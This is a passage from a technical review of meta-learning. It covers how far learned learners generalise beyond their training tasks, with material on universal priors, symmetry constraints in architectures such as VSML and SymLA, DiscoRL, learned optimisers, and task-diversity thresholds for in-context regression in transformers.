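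Within 512 rounds, the generator was producing programs for the Fibonacci sequence. In 164 million programs sampled at random, the researchers found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. As training continued, the learner's predictions improved steadily on text, images, speech and music it had never trained on, and they improved much faster than with random sampling. Given enough examples in its input, the learner could also reverse strings and look up paired items almost perfectly. Networks trained on randomly sampled programs showed little sign of such in-context learning.

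These models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used text and DNA data to choose settings such as the learning rate, though not to train weights. A generator of random grammars also did better than self-play on text and code, which suit its built-in structure. And practice on programs can't teach a network facts such as the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues accept this and distinguish such facts about a particular world from regularities like copying and recursion, which appear in many kinds of data.

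Both distributions allow any program, so the large difference between them must come from how they assign probability to programs. Including every program is therefore not enough in practice.

### A fixed prior that provably covers every task

*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for one statistical problem, training on a single fixed distribution gives nearly the best possible performance on all tasks.

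Suppose an insurer knows how many accidents each of n drivers had last year and wants to estimate each driver's underlying accident rate. A driver with no accidents probably doesn't have a rate of zero. How far each estimate should be from the driver's count depends on how rates vary among drivers, which the insurer has to infer from the same counts, an approach called empirical Bayes. Formally, each rate comes from an unknown distribution G₀ on the range from 0 to A, and each count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with that rate as its mean. A task is one choice of G₀. The learner's regret is its mean squared error minus that of an estimator that knows G₀.

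The training generator is very simple. It picks k rates at random between 0 and A, gives them random weights that add up to one, draws n drivers from the result and simulates their accidents. The number k grows extremely slowly, in proportion to log n / log log n, and was 10 in an experiment with 512 counts. Cannella and colleagues prove that the Bayes-optimal estimator for this generator satisfies

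$$\sup_{G_0}\ \mathrm{Regret}(G_0) \;\le\; C\,\frac{\log^3 n}{n\,(\log\log n)^2}$$

The supremum on the left is the worst case over every possible G₀, and C depends on A and on the constant used to set k. The lowest worst-case regret that any estimator can achieve is of order (log n / log log n)²/n, so using one fixed training distribution raises worst-case regret above this minimum by at most a factor of about log n.

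Many of these tasks lie outside the training distribution. Every training task has at most k different rates, while the rates of real drivers may form a smooth curve. The learner still succeeds because Poisson noise blurs the rates, so counts from a smooth curve look almost the same as counts from a few well-chosen rates. The generator gives enough probability to the neighbourhood of every such set of rates that the posterior settles there as counts accumulate. The two-coin learner has no close substitute for the 0.95 coin, because neither of its coins produces similar data.

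Several features make this problem tractable. The learner knows the form of the noise and the maximum rate A, and each rate is an independent draw from the same distribution. Above all, blurring leaves so little detail that a few parameters can approximate every possible distribution of counts. The paper reports similar results for Gaussian noise, where these features are also present.

The theorem covers the ideal estimator and assumes that a trained transformer comes close to it. In experiments, a transformer trained this way had lower regret than a strong classical method on two families of test distributions. However, the proof requires an amount of training data that grows faster than any power of n.

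### Whether the training objective favours simple models

Solomonoff induction favors short programs because its prior gives them more weight. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) argues that training to predict the next item produces a preference for simple models even without such a prior.

Their argument uses prequential coding, a way to compress a dataset with a learning algorithm A. Fit a model to the first i items, use it to encode the next one, refit with that item included, and repeat. Encoding an item to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the total length is

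$$L_{\text{preq}}(D; A) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} -\log_2 p_{A(d_1,\dots,d_i)}(d_{i+1})$$

This is the loss that next-item training minimises, summed over the sequence. A learner gets a short code only if it predicts well from little data. Learners that fit complicated models to the first few points predict badly early on, which lengthens their code.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested this by training one network to predict new points and another, with the same architecture, to reproduce points already in its input. With few examples, the first made better predictions on linear regression, on sums of sine waves and on a task based on the code-breaking game Mastermind. With many examples, the two were equally good. When the networks fitted polynomials to 15 noisy points, the one trained to reproduce its input used needlessly high powers to fit the noise.

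This shows that the objective discourages overfitting, but "simple" here means easy to encode for a learner already trained on the tasks. The code length leaves out the bits needed to describe the learner, which could store any amount of information about those tasks in its weights. The two-coin learner can encode a bias of 0.7 briefly but can't represent 0.95, so its code for 1,000 flips of the 0.95 coin is about 290 bits longer than necessary. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge this omission and argue that training on many datasets keeps the learner from memorising any one of them. However, preventing memorisation doesn't make the learner good at compressing a new kind of data.

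In one of their own experiments, they gave GPT-4 the rules of their Mastermind task and some examples, and read its prediction from its output probabilities. It did worse than a small network trained on Mastermind, and worse than predicting from how often each answer had appeared so far. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is much weaker than current models, so this is poor evidence about what broad pretraining can achieve today. But it does show that a low average loss on a huge range of text didn't guarantee a short code for an unfamiliar task.

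### The price of breadth

A limit of 69.3 nats is negligible over a million flips but useless over 20, because someone who ignored the data and always predicted heads with probability 0.5 would lose only 13.9 nats in total. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend Solomonoff's approach in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, but accept that these constants become large when the competitor is a specialised method with background knowledge.

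The constants also depend on the programming language. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that the difference for a given sequence can be arbitrarily large. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a universal prior can assign any probabilities to sequences up to a chosen length. Universality therefore guarantees nothing about the first million observations until someone picks a suitable language.

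Computing power sets a harder limit. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, a program can run it and generate a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor assigned the lower probability. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor's loss is at least 0.69 nats on every bit, so it never does better than chance. A trained network is a computable predictor, so there must be computable patterns it cannot learn. Grau-Moya and colleagues' generator also limits running time and memory, so every pattern that needs more of either is still outside the training distribution.

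*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) turned Putnam's argument into a lower bound on a predictor's complexity. The complexity of a sequence or predictor is the length of the shortest program for it, and a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The program that contradicts a predictor consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence it generates is hardly more complex than the predictor. No predictor learns the sequence built to contradict it, so if a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, that sequence must have complexity above n. The predictor's complexity must then be at least n, give or take a constant. This holds even with unlimited data and computing time.

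Legg also shows that a complexity only slightly above n is enough. Such a predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts with one whose output matches the data so far. To determine which programs to wait for, it needs to store the number that never stop producing output, which takes about n bits.

Legg's result limits what networks trained without outside data can learn. If a pseudorandom generator supplies the tasks and the starting weights, the training code and its random seed together form a program for the finished network. The network's complexity can't exceed that program's by more than a constant, even if the network has a trillion weights, and it will never learn some sequences whose complexity is within the same bound. More computing can't raise this limit, though data from the world can.

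This rules out a compact learner for all simple sequences, but perhaps not for those that matter. The sequences in the proof are constructed to defeat one particular predictor, and there is no obvious reason they would occur in nature. Legg also notes that simple predictors can learn some sequences of unlimited complexity. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning.

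Breadth has a price even when nobody is aiming for universality. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, describe each task by a set of numbers θ, such as the slopes in a linear regression, and compare training distributions π with thin and heavy tails. Heavy tails make extreme tasks less rare. For an ideal learner that has seen T examples of a task θ*, their limit on the average distance between the posterior and the true task has a leading term proportional to

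$$\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

Far from the centre, the logarithm grows with the square of the distance for a normal distribution, but only with the logarithm of the distance for a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution. At a distance of 10, ignoring constants and scale, it is 100 for the normal distribution and about 9 for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the density is zero at and around θ*, the error may not fall to zero however many examples the learner sees.

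The drawback of heavy tails is that the learner needs more training tasks. Extreme tasks are still uncommon in a heavy-tailed distribution, so a small sample represents them badly, and the paper's upper limit on the gap between training and test error rises as the tails get heavier. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression, using task distributions of equal variance. With unlimited training tasks, thin tails gave better results on tasks near the centre and heavy tails on distant ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

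### Where the generality comes from

Solomonoff's argument relies on the same proof as the Bayesian account of meta-learning, so it doesn't refute that account. It is an objection only to the pessimism people attach to the account, because a learner confined to its training distribution is hardly confined if the distribution covers every computable source.

But somebody has to supply that distribution. Grau-Moya and colleagues chose the programming language, the probability of each instruction and the limits on running time, and training then encoded the resulting prior in the networks' weights. Cowsik and colleagues' self-play generator learned its own distribution, but the researchers designed its starting point and reward.

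Ebtekar and colleagues apply the no-free-lunch theorem to whole series of tasks to prove that experience can't take over this job entirely. If every series is equally likely, even a learner that has seen a thousand tasks in full can't predict the next one better than chance. Experience with past tasks helps only a learner that already expects future tasks to resemble them. They propose favouring programs that are short for somebody with access to all the designer's information. They prove that another predictor can do much better only if its code contains information about the data that the designer lacked.

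Sterkenburg doubts that such a preference for short programs explains the success of Solomonoff induction. Its guarantee follows from dominance, a property of any prior that gives every computable source a positive weight. Even the restriction to computable sources is an assumption about the world, though a very mild one.

A bolder claim is that training on varied but limited tasks produces a learner that also succeeds on tasks outside that set. Solomonoff's prior can't support this claim because it covers every computable task. The self-play experiments are more relevant. Their generator would practically never have produced a photograph or a page of English, yet the learner got better at predicting both. A supporter of the narrow view can reply that programs, photographs and English all contain repetition and nesting, so the training tasks already contained the structure that helped. Cannella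 and colleagues could prove that their training tasks contained what every other task needed, but only because they had fixed the form of the noise and the range of the rates. Nobody can specify the possible tasks for text or robot control in that way, so the question has to be settled by experiment in those areas.

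## The view that the architecture must supply what the tasks lack

An engineer who knows something about the unfamiliar tasks can build that knowledge into the learner instead of the training tasks. If a regularity is absent from the training tasks, the outer loop does not favor learners that respect it, but an engineer can choose an architecture that allows only such learners. People who hold this third view expect a meta-trained learner to succeed on unfamiliar tasks to the extent that its built-in constraints fit those tasks.

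Many of these constraints are symmetries. A learner is equivariant if relabeling or transforming its input changes its output in a corresponding way. For the simplest symmetries, exactly what the constraint adds can be proved.

### What a symmetry adds to the training tasks

Suppose every training coin lands heads with probability 0.7. An unrestricted network learns to predict heads with probability 0.7 on every flip, because updating on earlier flips would never improve its score. Now suppose the network must treat heads and tails alike. If it gives heads a probability of 0.58 after heads-heads-tails, it must give tails a probability of 0.58 after tails-tails-heads. The best network of this kind makes the same predictions as one trained on equal numbers of 0.7 coins and 0.3 coins.

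The proof works for any finite group G of relabellings, meaning a set that also contains the reverse of each relabelling and every combination of them. Write g·x for the sequence x after relabelling g, |G| for the number of relabellings, and q(x), as before, for the probability that the learner gives to x. Equivariance means that q(g·x) = q(x) for every g. Replacing q(x) with q(g·x) therefore leaves the training loss unchanged, and so does averaging over the whole group:

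$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_x p(x)\log q(g\cdot x)$$

Collecting the terms for each relabelled sequence y = g·x gives

$$L(q) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log q(y), \qquad \bar p(y) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} p(g^{-1}\cdot y)$$

This is the loss for training on p̄, a distribution in which all relabelled versions of a task are equally likely. Among all learners, q = p̄ minimizes this loss, by the same argument as for the Bayesian learner. This learner is equivariant, because relabelling y only reorders the terms of the sum, so the constraint allows it. An equivariant learner trained on p therefore has the same optimum as an unrestricted learner trained on p̄.

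For coins, the group has two members: leave the flips alone, or swap heads and tails. Averaging the 0.7 coin over them gives the two-coin learner. These are the average excess losses over 1,000 flips, in nats:

| Coin's probability of heads | Trained on 0.7 coins, no constraint | Trained on 0.7 coins, heads-tails symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 339 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 200.5 | 201.2 |

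The constraint removes almost all of the loss on the 0.3 coin, which never came up in training. It doesn't reduce the loss on the 0.95 coin, because swapping heads and tails can only turn a 0.7 coin into a 0.3 coin.

The constraint also raises the loss on training tasks. The increase is at most ln |G|, because one of the terms in p̄(x) is p(x)/|G|. For the coin, this bound is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. The increase is small, but it gives the unrestricted learner the better training score, so without the constraint the outer loop would select the learner that fails on the 0.3 coin.

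The sine-wave learner whose predictions double whenever its data double differs because there are infinitely many possible scaling factors and no uniform average over them. The argument still works for one factor at a time. The learner's squared error on a wave of amplitude 8 is exactly four times its error on the same wave at amplitude 4, so a learner that is accurate at amplitude 4 is equally accurate at amplitude 8, relative to the wave's amplitude.

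### One small rule shared across a network

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same failure for an agent choosing between two levers. If the first lever gives a much larger reward in every training task, a recurrent network learns to pull it immediately and ignore the rewards. This strategy is optimal in training but fails completely when the second lever is better. A learner that can tell the levers apart only by their rewards has to learn from those rewards.

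Ordinary recurrent networks are prone to this because each unit has its own weights, which lets training fit a separate rule to each input and output. A network with N units can store facts about the training tasks in about N² weights, but it has only N activations for learning a new task.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, reversed this ratio with Variable Shared Meta-Learning (VSML). They replaced every weight of an ordinary network with a tiny LSTM. All the LSTMs run the same learned rule f, but each has its own memory. The LSTM on the connection from input a to output b updates its memory by

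$$s_{ab} \leftarrow f\big(s_{ab},\ \overrightarrow{m}_a,\ \overleftarrow{m}_b\big)$$

The first message carries the signal forward from the input, and the second carries information about the error back from the output. The outer loop adjusts only f, which has about 2,400 numbers, while the memories hold about 257,200. The network adds up messages without regard to order, so shuffling the inputs or outputs doesn't affect how well it learns. The same f also works in networks of any size.

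Kirsch and Schmidhuber meta-trained VSML on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The learner received 500 images one at a time and classified each before receiving its error. After meta-training, it learned MNIST from scratch faster than gradient descent did under the same conditions. The same rule also learned Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, although its final performance was slightly worse. A standard recurrent meta-learner badly overfitted the digits. In a separate experiment, Kirsch and Schmidhuber trained f on MNIST to copy the weight updates of backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients. The copy reached 90% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on Fashion-MNIST, so the shared rule is flexible enough to approximate backpropagation.

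Pictures of clothing aren't digits with the pixels reordered, so symmetry alone can't explain the success on Fashion-MNIST. The rule's small size probably matters too. Its 2,400 numbers leave little room for facts about digits, which pushes the outer loop towards a general way of linking images to labels. Kirsch and Schmidhuber say other ways of restricting the weights could conceivably have the same effect.

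They also tested whether VSML could learn to give the sign of the sum of random inputs, a task that has nothing in common with the image datasets. VSML learned this too, while three other meta-learners overfitted their training tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because VSML's training inputs also went through random projections, which hadn't helped the other systems. All of these problems were small, and VSML tended to stop improving too early.

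Kirsch and colleagues brought the design to reinforcement learning and called it SymLA. In a grid world where touching a heart earned +1 and touching a trap earned -1, a standard recurrent meta-learner learned to go straight to the hearts. When the researchers swapped the rewards, the recurrent meta-learner kept collecting hearts and lost points. SymLA learned which object to collect in both versions. Swapping the rewards is equivalent to swapping the two input channels that show hearts and traps, so the proof applies directly to this result. In exchange, SymLA started slowly, earning almost nothing at first even in the version it had trained on.

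Results on three classic control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, were similar. SymLA did just as well after the researchers shuffled the order of its observations and actions, while the standard meta-learner failed.

SymLA can also handle different numbers of levers. When trained with eight levers and tested with twelve, it earned 17 fewer units of reward over 100 pulls than always pulling the best lever would have. The loss was the same when it was trained with twelve. Training with only two levers gave a loss of 4.2 on two-lever tasks, compared with 12 after training with eight, but SymLA then generalised poorly to more levers. The architecture made transfer possible, but the outer loop could still find a rule that worked well only with two levers.

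In the most ambitious test, SymLA was meta-trained on a grid world and then learned to balance the pole. The symmetries don't guarantee this transfer, because no relabelling turns one problem into the other. The transfer also required random projections of the observations during meta-training.

### Gradient descent as the built-in part

Ordinary gradient descent already has these symmetries. It changes the weight between input a and output b by

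$$\Delta w_{ab} = -\alpha\, x_a\, \delta_b$$

where x_a is the signal entering the connection, δ_b is the error signal at its output and α is the step size. Every weight follows the same formula, so the order of the inputs doesn't matter as long as the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution.

MetaGenRL, an earlier system by Kirsch and others, keeps this formula and learns the objective that an agent minimises. The learned objective affects a weight only through δ_b, so the outer loop can't learn a special rule for one connection. The objective could still favour one action over another, so the designers made it process every action the same way and add up the results. In *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) reports that MetaGenRL was the first system to discover general-purpose learning algorithms that did well on diverse robot-control tasks. The thesis places meta-learners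 on a scale by how much structure they keep when learning a new task. Plain recurrent networks leave most to be learned from data, VSML and SymLA build in more structure, and MetaGenRL and MAML keep gradient descent.

MAML gives up one of gradient descent's symmetries because its starting weights are learned and can treat each input differently. What remains is an inner loop that responds to errors on any task. A model with a single weight shows how much this guarantees. Suppose the model predicts θx, the correct answer is cx, and k is the average of x² over the examples. If the loss is half the mean squared error, one gradient step gives

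$$\theta' - c = (1 - \alpha k)(\theta - c)$$

If the training inputs have k = 1, the outer loop can learn α = 1, and one step gives exactly the right slope. This still works for a slope ten times larger than any in training. But if the inputs are twice as large, k is 4, and every step multiplies the error by −3.

For a smooth loss, a small enough gradient step always reduces the error on the examples used to compute it, unless the gradient is already zero. This holds for MAML only if its step size is small enough for the new task. Too large a step size probably explains why its inner loop diverged on sine waves far outside the training range. Even a small enough step may not reduce the error on new data. Many curves fit five points from a wave of unfamiliar frequency, and gradient descent may find the wrong one.

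Finn and Levine proved the stronger result that, with a deep enough network, one MAML gradient step from suitable starting weights can approximate any learning algorithm. This result concerns what MAML can represent and doesn't imply that training finds starting weights that suit unfamiliar tasks. In *Local Nonparametric Meta-Learning*, Goo and Niekum (2020) accept that MAML is "technically universal" but point out that training tasks almost never cover everything a learner will meet.

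They hard-wired locality instead. Their system, MeRLOT, fits a separate small function around each data point and blends these functions, so predictions stay closer to nearby data. The tasks were curves made of straight and quadratic pieces. In training, the coefficients had sizes between 1 and 2, and the samples covered two or three pieces. The test curves had coefficients as large as 3, coefficients smaller than 1, or five or six pieces. By log loss, MeRLOT predicted all of these better than MAML and two other methods. By squared error, another method did better only when the coefficients were smaller than 1.

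### DiscoRL

DiscoRL is the strongest recent case of a learned rule inside a fixed gradient-descent learner. Its meta-network takes as input an agent's outputs, actions and rewards over a short stretch of experience, along with whether the episode ended. It doesn't receive the game's images directly, so it has little chance to memorise what a particular game looks like.

The meta-network outputs targets for the agent to move towards. One is for the policy π, the probabilities of the agent's actions. The others are for two sets of predictions, y and z, which have no preset meaning and which the outer loop can put to any use. The agent then lowers a loss of the form

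$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{u\,\in\,\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}} D\big(\hat u,\, u_\theta\big)\Big] + L_{\text{extra}}(\theta)$$

where u stands for each of the three outputs in turn, û is its target, D measures the distance between the two, and the last term trains some predictions whose meaning the researchers did fix, such as the expected reward of each action. Oh and colleagues found that the free predictions came to anticipate large rewards and how random the agent's policy would become.

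They discovered two versions of the rule, Disco57 from the 57 games of the Atari benchmark and Disco103 from those games plus two more collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. A reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives Disco57's Atari score as an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 13.86, ahead of all published hand-designed rules. Atari was the training set, so the held-out benchmarks are better evidence. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen and took third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game.

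Disco103 was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark compared. It reached human level on Crafter, a survival game, and came close to the best published result on the puzzle game Sokoban, neither of which was in its training set. But Disco103's discovery run also used nearly twice as much computation (2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, against 1,024 for 64), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding environments.

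*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested how much of this comes from the fixed parts. Gaspard kept the DiscoRL framework but meta-trained a new rule on 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Fresh agents then learned six human-designed games under four rules: the new one (GREMLIN), the same meta-network before training, Disco103, and DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015. The table shows mean scores after 4 million steps, where higher is better.

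| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The untrained rule used the same agents, the same gradient descent and the same kinds of target, but it did no better than random play on the generated games. These fixed parts are therefore not enough by themselves. Meta-training with them on 16 artificial games produced a rule that improved on the untrained one in all six human games. But the improvement was unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of the five GREMLIN agents scored above 270 and the other two scored 19 and 34. Gaspard also ran meta-training only once.

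Disco103 lost to DQN in four of the six games, including Breakout and Space Invaders, which were among its own training games. Gaspard's agents differed from those in the original Atari tests. They were small networks that read the game's memory instead of its images, and they trained for 4 million steps rather than 200 million. So a game that a learned update rule was trained on can still be a new task for it when the agent changes.

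Other tests of Disco103 also gave mixed results. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, multiplied the rewards in Catch, a simple ball-catching game, by factors from a thousandth to a thousand. Disco103 learned well across the range, but it failed at factors below one when Luo reset the rule's internal memory to zero after every update. Its robustness to small rewards therefore depended on a memory that the meta-network had learned to use. In a version of Catch that never restarts, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77, but on a tracking task DQN scored higher, 0.96 to 0.73. When Luo reversed the actions in Catch partway through training, Disco103 seemed to recover better than DQN, but the advantage disappeared once both stored the same amount of past experience.

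Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested the rule in games where a partner is also learning, a setting that was not part of its discovery. In Overcooked, a cooperative kitchen game, agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method. MAPPO's agents scored 18.49 with the partners they had trained with, but their habits led to frequent collisions with anyone else. In a short navigation task, a Disco103 team's score rose by 1.07, which hid the fact that the agent itself got slightly worse when paired with its original, untrained partner.

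### Learned optimisers and the missing constraint

Learned optimisers usually apply the same small network to every weight, so they have had the permutation symmetry since Andrychowicz and colleagues' 2016 version. They have still been fragile. The symmetry covers reordering the units in a layer, but not adding units or training for longer.

In *µLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) added a constraint for width. A unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from n inputs. If training moves all n weights by a similar amount in directions that reinforce each other, the change in the unit's output grows in proportion to n. An update that is safe at a width of 128 can therefore be far too large at 8,192. To correct for this, they divide the optimiser's update for hidden layers by n and make matching changes to the starting weights and the output layer.

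They meta-trained optimisers with and without this scaling, using the same tasks and the same amount of compute. Each task was to train a plain image-classification network of width 128, 512 or 1,024 for 1,000 steps. One scaled optimiser took 100 GPU-hours to meta-train and then worked smoothly on networks 8,192 units wide, while its unscaled counterpart diverged above 2,048. The researchers also ranked six optimisers on the largest version of each of five tasks, including a language model. After 5,000 steps, the two scaled learned optimisers had average ranks of 1.6 and 2.0, and the two unscaled ones came last with 5.2 and 5.8.

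The scaled optimisers also did better on deeper networks, with 16 layers instead of 3, and on longer runs of 25,000 steps. The theory behind the scaling covers only width, so it didn't predict these gains. Thérien and colleagues suspect the gains come from keeping the signals inside the network at a stable size. This resembles VSML's success on clothing, where a constraint chosen for one kind of change also helped with another.

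A system can let the optimiser adapt to new tasks when it meets them, instead of predicting how they will differ. *M-L2O* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a MAML-style outer loop to find an optimiser that a few updates could adjust. With five adaptation steps, it converged much faster than an ordinary learned optimiser on several standard test problems outside its training distribution. The paper's analysis also suggests why long runs are hard. Its upper bound on how much a change of task can alter the optimiser's own gradients grows exponentially with the number of steps in the run.

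### When the constraint is wrong

The ln |G| limit suggests that a wrong symmetry does little harm when the group is small. If the first lever is always better, a learner that treats both levers alike needs only a few pulls to learn this. For ten interchangeable labels, the limit is ln 10!, or 15.1 nats over the learner's lifetime.

With a large group, the harm can be severe. Suppose a learner has to give the same probability to every ordering of the same heads and tails, and every training sequence alternates perfectly for 1,000 flips, starting with heads. An unrestricted learner would predict every flip correctly. The restricted learner has to give this sequence the same probability as every other sequence with 500 heads, so even the best such learner loses about 689 nats. More training wouldn't help, because the constraint excludes the right answer. For ordinary coins, though, the same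 constraint is harmless, and the learner doesn't have to discover that order is irrelevant.

### Symmetric data instead of a symmetric learner

The proof also supports an objection to the whole approach. If the constraint is equivalent to training on relabelled copies, an engineer could keep a flexible network and add the copies to the training data. For the coin, this requires only one extra kind of task.

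The two methods differ when there are too many copies to sample. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 pixels, which allow about 10¹⁹³⁰ orderings. A training run could sample only a tiny fraction of these, so a flexible network would have to generalise from the sampled orderings to the rest. An equivariant architecture handles all of them without having been trained on them. But researchers can generate copies for transformations that nobody knows how to build into a network. SymLA's transfer from the grid world to the pole used both built-in permutation symmetry and random projections in the training data.

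### How much the designer contributes

A supporter of the narrow view can accept every result above, because that view allows for built-in structure such as the division by n. Theorists had already worked out the corresponding rule for hand-designed optimisers. In Thérien and colleagues' comparison, Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser, ranked 2.6 with the same kind of scaling, while AdamW, a close variant without it, ranked 3.8. The scaled learned optimisers still finished ahead of both, even though the researchers had tuned the hand-designed ones separately for each task at width 1,024, so meta-learning contributed something too.

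The designer's contribution can also be very general. A designer can make a learner insensitive to the order of its inputs without knowing which object in the grid world earns a reward, or even that there will be a grid world. Because this one decision applies to an enormous number of tasks, it can help more than further training tasks would.

Relying on the architecture limits how much of the design work meta-learning can take over. Kirsch wants AI systems to improve their own learning algorithms with as little human engineering as possible, and objects that systems such as MetaGenRL still depend on many human-designed parts that they can't modify, including backpropagation. If one of those parts is wrong for a new kind of task, training on more tasks won't let the outer loop replace it.

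## How far learners generalise as training tasks become more varied

Adding more training tasks might help a learner only by narrowing the gaps between them, in which case the training tasks still limit what it can learn. Variety might instead produce a general method, and then there should be a point at which the learner stops relying on the particular tasks it trained on. Linear regression is a good setting for finding that point because there are exact formulas for both the best learner that relies on its training tasks and the best general learner.

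*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) gave early evidence that transformers learn a general method. A transformer predicted the values of unseen linear functions of 20 variables about as accurately as least squares, the standard way of fitting such functions. But it had trained on an unlimited supply of functions, so a learner that was only Bayes-optimal for its training distribution would have done the same. Separating the two explanations requires limiting the number of training tasks.

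### From memorised tasks to ridge regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on a fixed set of M tasks and then tested it on new ones. Each task is a list w of eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The transformer sees up to 16 examples of a task, each with a random input x and a target y = w·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.25. The researchers drew the M training tasks once but generated fresh examples of them throughout training. The test tasks came from the same normal distribution.

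The predictor with the lowest possible training loss knows the M tasks and estimates w as a weighted average of them:

$$\hat w_{\text{memory}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w^{(i)}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(l)}\!\cdot x_j)^2\big)}$$

This predictor gives more weight to stored tasks that better fit the examples so far. With enough examples, one task usually has nearly all the weight, so the predictor more or less looks up the closest match.

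The best predictor for the whole normal distribution is ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their targets and I is the identity matrix. This is least squares with the estimate shrunk slightly towards zero. The M training tasks don't appear in the formula.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. It was nearly optimal on the training tasks and bad on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor, which also gets there eventually.

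The threshold was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Just below it, training on more examples of the same tasks moved the transformer further from ridge regression, while above it, more examples moved it closer, even though the memorising predictor would have scored better in training. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

By a rough calculation, 32,768 tasks are too few to cover the space. A new task of typical length, about 2.8, lies roughly 0.95 away from its nearest neighbour in the training set. Predicting with that neighbour would add about 0.9 to the average squared error, more than three times the noise variance. The transformer did about as well as ridge regression, so it wasn't just picking the nearest task. The threshold also only doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 2¹⁴ at 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ at 32, whereas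 the number of tasks needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Raventós and colleagues also tested a memorising predictor that replaces each stored task with a narrow range of similar ones. They tuned the width of that range for new tasks, but the transformer still outperformed this predictor at moderate task diversity.

Like the learner that trains on 50 coins and allows for biases between theirs, the transformer succeeds on new tasks because it does not reach the optimum for its training tasks. Capacity seems to matter, since more layers or wider internal representations raised the small transformer's threshold, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the larger one's.

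### Whether the general method lasts

If learners use the general method only temporarily, longer training should make them narrow again. Raventós and colleagues tested this by training small transformers for up to 2 million steps. When task variety was below the threshold, the transformers approached ridge regression, the general method, and then drifted away from it, but when variety was above the threshold, they kept getting closer to it.

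*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) disputes the second half of that claim. In its experiments, transformers past the threshold kept moving closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor. With 256 or 512 tasks, they seemed to approach the memorising predictor faster. The paper expects transformers to end up memorising at every level of task diversity it examined.

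Both findings could be right if there are two thresholds, as *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) argues. Memorising takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the general mechanism takes about the same time to form however many tasks there are. Past the first threshold, the general mechanism therefore forms first. The second threshold probably reflects how many tasks a network can store and retrieve. Between the two thresholds, the network would generalise only temporarily, until it had memorised the training tasks.

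Theoretical work on simpler models finds similar results. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies documents generated from a set of topics. With enough topics, the general solution appears first, and a specialised one later replaces it. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

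So the training objective still favours the memorising learner, and the general one remains because training stops or the network lacks the capacity to memorise more. This is a weaker kind of generality than advocates of broad training hope for, although a system still benefits from it if training stops in time.

### New image datasets from transformed digits

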